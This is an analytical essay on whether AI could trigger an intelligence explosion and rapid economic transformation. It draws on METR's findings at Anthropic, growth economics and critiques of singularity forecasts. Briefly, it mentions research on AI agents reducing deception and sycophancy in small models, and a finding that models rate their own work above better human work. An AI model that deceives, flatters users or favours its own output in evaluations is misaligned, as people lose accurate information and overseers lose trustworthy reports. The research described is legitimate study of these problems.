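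The most substantial challenge is to the 80 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computers for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With research compute fixed, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much effective labour. If research compute grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough, and labour then supplies only 55 per cent of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by that 55 per cent would give AI a share of about 44 per cent. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below half.

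His argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, so its strength depends on how much research compute the company actually added. But it shows that the usual reading of METR's result is incomplete, because extra experiments could have contributed even if training compute did not grow faster. If AI assistance helped only because Anthropic also bought more computers for experiments, the feedback loop would depend on hardware as well as software.

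### What code and surveys measure

Other figures from Anthropic are much larger. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that the company contributed over 45 times as much code per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An Anthropic essay quoted by the link blog skybrian gives an eightfold rise for the typical engineer by the second quarter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

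| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | 45-fold | 2024 |
| Productivity by staff's own estimate | 12-fold | Working without AI |
| Code merged by the typical engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8-fold | 2024 |
| Growth of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models | 1.9-fold | Before October 2025 |
| Growth of benchmark scores, with other laboratories' models | 1.4-fold | Earlier trend |

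The rows have different baselines, but the numbers for activity are larger than those for progress. Code is only one input to research, and it became much easier to produce. Some of it may be longer than necessary, or serve projects that nobody would have bothered with before. The essay that skybrian quotes also reports that many Anthropic staff had thought Claude's code worse than their colleagues', although the gap was closing fast.

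METR (2026) worked out what the eightfold rise in code implies about researchers' productivity. The result depends on how well code can replace the rest of their work, such as thinking of ideas and interpreting results. If code replaces that work badly, researchers spend less of their time coding, so they must write code at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, and their overall productivity rises 2.75-fold. If code replaces it well, they spend almost twice as much time coding and write only 4.2 times as much per hour. In Greenblatt's formula, with compute fixed, a 2.75-fold rise in labour makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to what METR later measured.

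Surveys are even less reliable. In a controlled trial from 2025, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. They believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial doesn't show how AI affects productivity now, but it is a good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own productivity. METR (2026) raised the same concern about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and also objected to the survey's small sample and wording.

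METR started a new trial with more programmers in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported in February that the results had become unreliable because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those programmers probably benefit most from AI, so a trial without them underestimates the speed-up.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This measure is closer than lines of code to what an intelligence explosion requires. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Hong found that models favour their own work over better human work. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and less through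 fully autonomous contributions. Claude may therefore lead many minor pieces of work but few important ones.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on that share. He forecasts that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The two published figures, 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, allow a wide range of dates. A straight line through them reaches 100 per cent in early 2028, while an S-curve passes 90 per cent by February 2027. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to automate.

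### Research judgement

Some of that remaining work is deciding what to try. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that AI is much better at finding a method that meets a given target than at choosing between research directions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers could measure each failure, so the agents could try a method, check its score and try again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

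An earlier Anthropic experiment had a similar outcome. Nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. A strong model trained this way normally falls short of its full performance. The agents' methods recovered 97 per cent of the shortfall, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent. In both studies the agents did real research, but people chose the problem and supplied the measure of success.

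In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) removed that measure. They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In November, Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

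With 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the best model was hardly distinguishable from guessing. For the same reason, the test cannot show that newer models became worse. The evidence for a gap between the models and people is stronger. Expert agreement is an imperfect standard, however, because experts disagree with one another and may share the same blind spots. Carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results would be a stronger test, but it would be slow and expensive.

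AI with poor research judgement can still speed up research if experiments need little compute, because a laboratory can try ten mediocre ideas and keep the one that works. But when each experiment occupies thousands of chips for a month, choosing badly wastes most of the laboratory's compute. Weak judgement therefore makes the shortage of compute more serious, and people who choose experiments well remain valuable even when AI does nearly everything else.

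### From a faster pace to a runaway

A doubled pace is what one would expect at the start of an intelligence explosion, but it would also follow from a very good tool. The argument from METR's result to a runaway needs five claims:

1. Anthropic's models are improving faster than before.
2. AI assistance caused a large part of the increase.
3. Better AI systems speed up research more than worse ones do.
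4. This extra speed outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
5. It continues to do so without ever more staff and computers.

METR's evidence supports the first claim well for tasks with clear answers, and the second moderately well. The third is plausible, since staff using the newest internal model reported twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR did not establish the fourth, that r exceeds 1. The fifth distinguishes a loop in software from ordinary growth in a rich company.

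An example shows why the first two claims are not enough. Suppose r is exactly 1, so each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last. If a laboratory with a fixed staff needs 12 months for the next doubling, the two after that take 24 and 48 months. With an AI tool that doubles the staff's output but never improves, the three doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months. AI has made the laboratory twice as fast, but its progress still slows down. If the tool instead becomes twice as productive with every doubling of software, each doubling takes the same time, and a runaway needs r above 1.

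Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop is a 15 per cent rise in research productivity for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 14 points a year, productivity would have to rise about sevenfold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, a doubled pace at Anthropic implies a rise of about 3.5-fold if research compute stayed fixed, and less if it grew. By this rough check, the loop was already strong in October 2026 but not yet self-sustaining.

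The comparison is crude because it combines a public index with one company's internal measure. The staff surveys suggest a stronger feedback loop. If the newest internal model was no more than five points ahead of Mythos 5, and productivity really doubled from one to the other, that would meet the threshold.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and thought there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, replies that faster programmers only increase demand for computers, because new ideas still need testing. METR's view deserves more weight for the coming year because METR had examined compute for experiments and O'Shei had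 not. O'Shei also asks what will happen when the early improvements run out, which a 12-month outlook is too short to show.

Anthropic's position is similar. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. OpenAI has said, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released outside the company to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. Such thresholds mark when a company should take more precautions, and a company can cross one while r is still below 1.

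A laboratory could test whether returns are high enough by randomly assigning teams either its newest model or an older one, with equal staff and compute, and measuring how much each team improves training efficiency. Repeating this with several generations of models would show how much each gain in capability speeds up research. The laboratory would also need to record how much research each further gain in efficiency takes, since the difficulty may rise just as fast. If the benefit from each new model kept exceeding the added difficulty, r would be above 1.

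Two further measurements would show whether people or computing power is limiting the loop. One is the number of hours of human judgement behind each unit of progress, which should fall towards zero if AI is taking over. The other is progress per unit of research compute. If it rises with each new model, AI is choosing or designing experiments better, but if it stays flat while the compute budget grows, the laboratory is speeding up by using more compute. Anthropic probably has much of the data for both. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure, so outsiders may depend increasingly on records like these.

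## Would superhuman computers transform the world quickly?

METR measured a faster pace inside one laboratory, but the claim is that superhuman computers would transform the wider world. Economists usually look for such a transformation in the growth rate of total output.

### Three eras of growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that the economy's growth rate has already made two great jumps and could make another. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides history into eras in which the economy doubled at roughly fixed intervals. For hunter-gatherers, he uses population as a stand-in for output. Their population rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over some two million years, doubling about every 250,000 years.

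| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If a new era sped growth up by a similar factor, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson gives a doubling time of a week to a month, which is faster than his own factors imply. His earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), said only that the data "weakly" suggest such an era might begin within a century.

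The historical pattern is only weak evidence of another jump, because it consists of two jumps and the figures for the distant past are rough guesses. It also gives little help with dates. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as the farming era did, the next jump is overdue. If it lasts for as many as a still more speculative era of brain growth in animals, Hanson expects the jump around 2075. There was no sign of one in the mid-2020s, when the world economy grew by about 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. But the history does show that growth rates can change enormously, so a few decades of steady growth are poor evidence that the rate can never jump again.

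### Copying workers

Hanson's better argument is a causal one, that a machine able to do most mental work would relieve a shortage affecting every industry. Most inventions improve one part of the economy, and the rest limits the gains. He calculates that even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing equipment, which accounts for less than a tenth of American output. Every industry needs human time, however, and about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes on wages.

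A company could also train one such machine intensively as a worker and then copy it, whereas a person takes some twenty years to raise and educate. In a standard model of the economy, where labour has a weight of two-thirds, doubling the machines and buildings while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26 per cent. Doubling the workers as well doubles output. Once companies can buy more AI workers, labour grows along with the economy, and a shortage of people no longer limits the gains from investment.

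Suppose an AI worker and its equipment cost $50,000 and earn $25,000 a year after expenses. If the owners reinvest everything, the AI workforce grows by half each year and doubles in about 21 months. Hanson expects falling computer prices to speed up this growth, and a larger computer industry to make prices fall faster. The machines need only match human ability for this to work, but there must be enough chips, power and useful work for all the copies.

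Hanson expected the change to be sudden because he thought the first human-level machines would be copies of scanned brains. He pictured human tasks as land and machine tasks as a rising sea. So far the sea has risen slowly, and machines have often made the remaining human work more valuable. Mass production of cars in the 1920s raised the pay of machinists and designers, though it lowered that of saddle makers. Brain copies would be about as good as people at nearly every task, so a small further rise would cover many jobs at once.

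AI has instead developed unevenly. Current systems can prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, but they still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office research. Machines are therefore more likely to take over tasks one group at a time, and the growth Hanson describes would arrive only once few essential tasks still required humans.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

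In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code might go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or less. He argued that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and follow the same general plan, yet give humans far greater abilities than that difference would suggest. A modest improvement in a machine's design might likewise lead to a disproportionate gain in its abilities.

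Hanson answered by citing Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's laboratory built tools to improve its own work, including its toolmaking. The tools were brilliant, but the laboratory did not take over the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's self-improvement loop was too weak, because the tools sped up only a small part of the work and did not improve the researchers' brains.

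They also disagreed about where ability comes from. Hanson thought it came mostly from many small improvements, which firms buy, copy and trade, so a leader would gain more by exchanging with others than by working alone. He added that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain but other countries soon copied it. Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems with different designs could swap parts so easily, and saw no reason for a system far ahead of its rivals to do so.

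Events so far favour Hanson. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, from competing companies, were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate. But no laboratory had yet entered a runaway, which is when Yudkowsky expected the gap to open. If AI research becomes ten times as fast once a laboratory reaches a certain level, a laboratory with a three-month lead will make 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival reaches that level.

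The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, expects rivals to catch up, since even the most closely guarded military technologies, from machine guns to nuclear weapons, have spread. But the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb of 1945, and in four years a project moving at ten times the normal pace would make four decades' worth of progress. Whether such a lead would let one project dominate depends on how quickly it could turn better software into weapons, factories or money.

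### The slowest tenth

Suppose that developing a new drug takes ten years, and that AI makes nine of those years' work instantaneous. The remaining year, spent waiting for patients to respond in a trial, still takes a year. The whole process is therefore ten times as fast, even though nine-tenths of it takes no time at all. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

where p is the share of the time that AI can shorten and k is how many times faster that part becomes.

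| Share that AI speeds up | Whole process if that part is 10 times faster | Whole process if that part is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Thorstad used the same arithmetic against an intelligence explosion, but the wider economy has more slow parts than AI research, such as building power stations, changing laws and persuading customers. Economists call these slow parts weak links. Jones (2026) observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. In the working-paper version, Jones adds that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

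This is a strong argument against an economy that doubles every month, but a weaker one against transformation. If everything became ten times as fast, fifty years of ordinary change would fit into five, which most people would experience as an abrupt break. The slow tenth of the process may also speed up, because once the rest takes no time, any time saved there shortens the whole process. Cutting the year-long trial to six months would double the speed again.

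Estimates for the whole economy vary widely even within one model. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) divides American production into tasks and measures how much growth came from machines taking them over. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to a summary of their talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Automation raised growth mainly by moving tasks from workers, whose productivity rises slowly, to machines that keep improving.

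Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their paper's figures of 4 per cent higher output by 2040 and a growth explosion that may become detectable only after 2100. But in their fastest scenario, where Moore's law applies everywhere, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, enough to double output in under six years. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30 per cent by then, because automation would come earlier than Jones assumes. The weak links alone therefore do not determine the speed of change, which depends heavily on how soon machines can do the tasks that are hardest to automate.

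### More code, few more releases

Software is an early test because programmers adopted AI sooner than almost anyone else. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and measured the effect at successive stages of production. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from tools that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

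| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. People still had to review the changes, fit them together and decide when a product was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for extra review.

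They also derive how much a stage can gain if the stage before it produces unlimited output while human effort stays fixed. For elasticities below 1, the limit is

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the weight of the automated input. With a weight of 0.9, an elasticity of 0.5 gives the tenfold limit of the drug example. The estimated elasticity of 0.25 gives a limit of only about 2.2. The true limit would be higher, because developers who no longer write code can spend more time on review.

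Some of the gap may come from how output is counted, since a release counts once whether it contains one new feature or twenty. The study also omits most software that firms write for their own use. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

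This is good evidence that, as long as people control the later stages, AI affects final output much less than it affects a single task. It is weaker evidence of how long people will keep that control. Agents that prepare a whole pull request became available only in 2025, and each generation of tools has handled later stages of the work than the one before.

### Six tests for an economic singularity

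Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the economy as a whole. Quiggin had asked whether people buy enough extra computing as it gets cheaper. Nordhaus also asked whether producers can substitute information for labour, energy and materials. Runaway growth requires an elasticity of substitution above 1 in production. If the elasticity is below 1 in both production and consumption, better computers eventually add little to growth, because people still need things that computers can't provide, such as food.

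In one simulation, Nordhaus keeps the number of workers constant, has capital improve by 10 per cent a year and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then rises beyond the chart's range after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, notes that the rate of innovation is constant in this model. Growth accelerates only because capital gradually earns a larger share of income.

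Nordhaus then checked six predictions against American data up to about 2015. He counted growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity, a rate that doubles output in less than four years.

| Prediction | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
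| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Rising, but slowly | Weakly positive |
| Faulty statistics hide fast productivity growth | No broad sign of it in other industries | Negative |

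Nordhaus estimated that a singularity would be about a century or more away if the two positive trends continued. The tests are convincing evidence that computers had not begun to transform growth by 2015. But they can't establish what superhuman machines would do, because the trends come from a period when machines assisted people rather than replaced them. Nordhaus makes this point himself, using aircraft as an example. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it to none removes the limit on output per pilot.

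Nordhaus and Hanson reach opposite conclusions about wages. In Nordhaus's simulation, workers receive a vanishing share of income, but their wages are rising by 200 per cent a year by year 80, because machines cannot fully replace them. Hanson assumes that machines can eventually replace workers fully, so competition pushes wages down to what it costs to run a machine, far below what a person needs to live. People would then depend on owning property or shares. The same rapid growth could therefore make most people very rich or leave them destitute, depending on how completely machines replace labour and who owns the machines.

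### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformation to take decades even if AI keeps improving quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the four stages that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI must go through: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The earlier stages depend on lessons from the later ones, so better models alone cannot speed up the whole process.

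The game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of training because it could learn by playing against itself. But self-driving cars have taken two decades because developers had to test them on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but, in hospitals, missed two-thirds of cases.

Earlier technologies fit this account. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised growth noticeably only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy and workers had to move into factories (IMF, 2025). In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per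 cent of users chose them on a given day.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, calls the evidence mixed. Research in Denmark found that AI had almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024, but firms often have to invest in a new technology for years before it pays off. The research also covered tools that people had to learn to use. Unlike a steam engine, which could not help to redesign the factory, a sufficiently capable AI could learn how an organisation works, as a new employee does, and install itself.

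Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main bottlenecks, such as regulation, lie outside the technology and that improving an AI's design cannot remove them. They concede in a footnote to the newsletter that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's finding at Anthropic a year later makes that concession more important.

Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier inventions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* similarly argues that systems able to replace people in much of their work would be unlike any previous technology, even if they took decades to arrive. Both criticisms are fair, but neither shows that change would be fast.

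### Once machines are better at everything

The evidence that change would be slow comes from economies in which people do essential work. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a stage that no longer needs human review has no upper limit, so an economy in which no stage needed human review could grow far faster than their data suggest. A superintelligence would not create such an economy immediately, because people or robots would still have to lay cables and care for patients. The first capable robots would have to come from existing factories, which are built and staffed largely by people.

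Materials, energy and the time that physical processes take would still limit how quickly superhuman computers could transform the world. Nordhaus doubts that resources would stop growth soon. ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, used about 55 watts for each calculation per second, and by 2017 a desktop machine needed about a ten-trillionth of that. Physical delays are harder to shrink, though many are longer than they have to be. In January 2020, scientists settled the design of Moderna's Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. The American regulator authorised it eleven months later, and trials took up most of that time. The fastest vaccine before the pandemic had taken about four years. Developers beat that record by running steps in parallel and making doses before they had the trial results.

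That example suggests that superhuman machines could compress decades of progress into years in many fields. For the whole economy to double every month, however, factories, mines and power plants would have to multiply at an unprecedented speed. The pace would also depend partly on human choices. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep supervising AI systems, and a law could require a human signature even where the machine's judgement was better. Each signature would slow the process, and firms or countries that did without it would gain an advantage.

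## What does the objection that "everything that can go right will go right" claim?

People who raise this objection grant that superhuman computers are possible, but they claim that singularity forecasters treat the absence of significant setbacks as normal, when it would be unusually lucky. A setback can be anything that delays or stops progress, from a chip shortage to a nuclear war. The objectors say the forecasts leave out failures such as a breakdown in the loop that speeds up AI research or in the effort to build factories, power plants and robots.

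The phrase reverses Murphy's law, "anything that can go wrong will go wrong", named after Edward Murphy, an engineer who worked on the US Air Force's rocket-sled tests in 1949. Engineers use Murphy's law as a rule of caution. If someone can fit a part backwards, someone eventually will, so engineers design the part to fit only one way. The reversed rule is jokingly called Yhprum's law, "Murphy" spelt backwards, and a planner who followed it would allow no spare time or money. No one knows who first worded the objection this way, but several critics have made similar arguments.

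Hardly anyone literally believes that everything that can go right will go right, so the objection must be that forecasters reason as if they did. A badly argued forecast can still come true, and one that ignores delays may only need a later date. In 2005, Kurzweil put the singularity 40 years away. Even if he ignored every possible delay, the work would have to take about 2.4 times as long as he expected for the singularity to arrive in the next century.

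### Three charges in one phrase

Critics can mean at least three things by the phrase, and a forecaster may be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

| Charge | What the forecaster allegedly does | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-case date | Works out when the event would happen if nothing delayed it, and calls this the expected date | A range of dates that gives real weight to "much later" and "never", or a record of dates that prove too late as often as too early |
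| Settled ifs | Names several conditions, then reasons as if events had already met them all | Conditions that stay attached to the conclusion, or an argument that survives the failure of any one of them |
| Good outcome | Assumes that people will be glad of the result | A serious account of how the result could be terrible and what might prevent that |

The objection relies on the fact that a project can run late by much more than it can finish early. A ten-year project can finish at most ten years early, but it can finish thirty years late or never. A date that assumes smooth progress is therefore near the early end of the realistic range. Psychologists call planning from such dates the planning fallacy.

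### Best-case dates

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputed Kurzweil's date in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He granted that a singularity is compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen if humans survive long enough. He also shared Kurzweil's values, and said he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that would rid the world of loneliness, disease and death.

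Aaronson and Kurzweil differed over setbacks. Aaronson acknowledged that Kurzweil knew about interruptions such as the Great Depression and the Second World War, but Kurzweil still expected present trends to continue almost unabated until they reached physical limits. Aaronson instead saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed, and thought that people could now wipe themselves out, leaving no survivors to start again.

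The objection that Kurzweil gives a best-case date is fairly strong, though he has a partial answer. A trend line fitted to the whole twentieth century already includes two world wars and a depression, so anyone who extends it is assuming setbacks of the usual size, which is less rash than assuming none. But the century had no setback as bad as a nuclear war between great powers. The 2045 date also requires the price of computing to fall about twice as fast as it has in recent years, according to Kurzweil's own figures.

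Aaronson gave several other reasons for doubt. In his own field, researchers can often state a problem exactly and know what would count as a solution, but still have no idea how far away it is. He thought building human-level AI was like that, with many easier questions to answer first. He also thought that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.

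Another of Aaronson's reasons was the Doomsday argument, which uses probability to question the assumption that we live at the very start of a long human history. If civilisations everywhere grew exponentially until they exhausted their planets and died, most beings who ever live would live shortly before the end, when populations are largest. They would see a crowded planet under strain. Aaronson knew the rebuttals and treated the argument only as a check on optimism.

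His last reason was his experience studying machine learning and programming football-playing robots at Cornell. If forced to guess, he expected human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia".

Yudkowsky replied beneath the post that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. When flight and atomic energy were a century off, they looked fifty years away or impossible, and they still looked that way five years before they arrived. Yudkowsky's argument is the stronger one, because if nobody can judge the distance, "many centuries" has no more support than 2045. Another reader, Michael Vassar, pointed out a tension in the post. Hardly any goal in history has taken centuries of steady work to reach, and by Aaronson's own reasoning, people would probably have discovered a flaw in such a goal before reaching it.

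Aaronson's view of AI looks very different in 2026. He began working on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022, and Bloggingheads.tv (2026) introduces him as a former alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI do what people intend. In February, Aaronson (2026) announced that he was hosting a talk at the University of Texas at Austin by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Later that month, Shapira (2026) discussed Aaronson's post "Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance" in the livestream *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance*. By November, according to Zvi in *AI #196*, Aaronson had responded to the run of mathematical proofs by AI with one expletive repeated four times.

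Hosting a speaker does not mean agreeing with him, and the title of Aaronson's post includes the word "possibly". But Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia now looks far too long. He gave too little weight to the chance that research would go well, which is the opposite of the mistake he saw in Kurzweil. His warnings about war and folly hold up better, because faster progress in AI does not by itself make people wiser.

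The objection that forecasters assume the best case also fits Musk, who predicted human-level AI for 2025 and then postponed the date by a year. It does not fit everyone who expects a singularity. In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky called Moore's law a red herring and denied that anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive. He could still be wrong about the event, but he did not predict its date by extrapolating a smooth curve.

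### When "if" turns into "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes how a single sentence can make a possibility seem nearly certain. The sentence starts with "if" and a remote technology, then gives a consequence that needs attention now. By the second half, the technology no longer seems remote. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

His clearest example concerns research on ageing. One can legitimately say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a form of murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

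He contrasts this with a warning that if global warming continues, the sea will cover the Netherlands within decades. People who heard such warnings asked whether the trend was real and how to stop it, rather than starting with an ethics for life under water. Likewise, before asking how to live with the results of an intelligence explosion, one has to ask whether AI research yields high enough returns and whether laboratories can get enough compute.

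Nordmann found the slide in serious publications as well as among enthusiasts. *The Guardian* had reported a prediction that within 30 years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants, and had called this anything but far-fetched. Nordmann complained that the newspaper based this judgement on other people's even bolder predictions rather than on the views of brain scientists or medical researchers. He thought Moore's law had a similar effect, because it made "if present trends continue" sound like an assurance that they would.

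In his *IEEE Spectrum* essay a year later, Nordmann suggested why experts let this happen. Specialists are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own field, but in a large joint project they have to trust claims from other fields. An electronics engineer relies on a physiologist, for example, and a cognitive scientist relies on a physicist. Each expert may therefore doubt the claims in their own field while nobody doubts the project as a whole. Nordmann offers no data for this, but it is a plausible explanation of forecasts like Kurzweil's, which need success in computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology together. He overstates his case when he says that singularitarians extend Moore's law indefinitely. Even Aaronson, who also doubted Kurzweil's forecast, acknowledged that Kurzweil did not.

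Nordmann is also less convincing when he turns to AI. He quotes Bostrom, who had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses him of treating a lack of certainty as equal odds. Yet Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved thought, and his claim remained conditional. A severe enough outcome can justify preparation even when it is unlikely, which is why householders buy fire insurance. Nordmann has a better point when he argues that attention is scarce and that thinking about a distant possibility takes time from present problems. But he called human-level AI by 2050 "incredible", and with 24 years still to go, Bostrom's caution looks more reasonable.

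Some of the best-known advocates of the singularity state their conditions openly. Speaking to computer-systems specialists at a USENIX conference, Vinge (2005) told them not to trust any trend extrapolation or "a single grand projection", and to work out several credible scenarios instead. He offered four:

- Computing collapses, perhaps because one fault or attack disables chips everywhere.
- Hardware levels off, and programmers spend their careers maintaining old software.
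- A technological singularity occurs.
- Governments build law enforcement into every device.

Vinge called the singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters", so his forecast is explicitly conditional on avoiding disaster. His second scenario also covers a setback well short of disaster. Nor does his remark imply that a singularity is more likely than not. Suppose disasters have a 40 per cent chance, a singularity 25 per cent, a levelling-off 20 per cent and everything else 15 per cent. The singularity is then the most likely of the non-disasters, but the odds are three to one against it. Vinge gave no figures, so his remark is consistent with this example and with a much higher chance of a singularity.

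In the same talk he described the weakness that the objection is about, which is that people are happy to ignore a catastrophic risk that nobody can quantify as long as taking it keeps bringing greater rewards. His example was society's growing dependence on microchips. He wanted to encourage hobbyists who build machines without semiconductors, because their skills might save civilisation after a collapse.

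Chalmers states his condition just as openly, attaching "absent defeaters" to every premise. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon went further in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), which they wrote for the Singularity Institute. Citing Nordmann, they refused to tell detailed stories about the future because a story with many probable steps can still be improbable as a whole. They also declined to assume that Moore's law would continue, that faster hardware would bring better software, or that progress in AI would speed up. Instead they looked for outcomes that could come about in several different ways. They listed things that might slow AI down, including running out of easy discoveries, societal collapse and a loss of interest in building it. They claimed only a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100.

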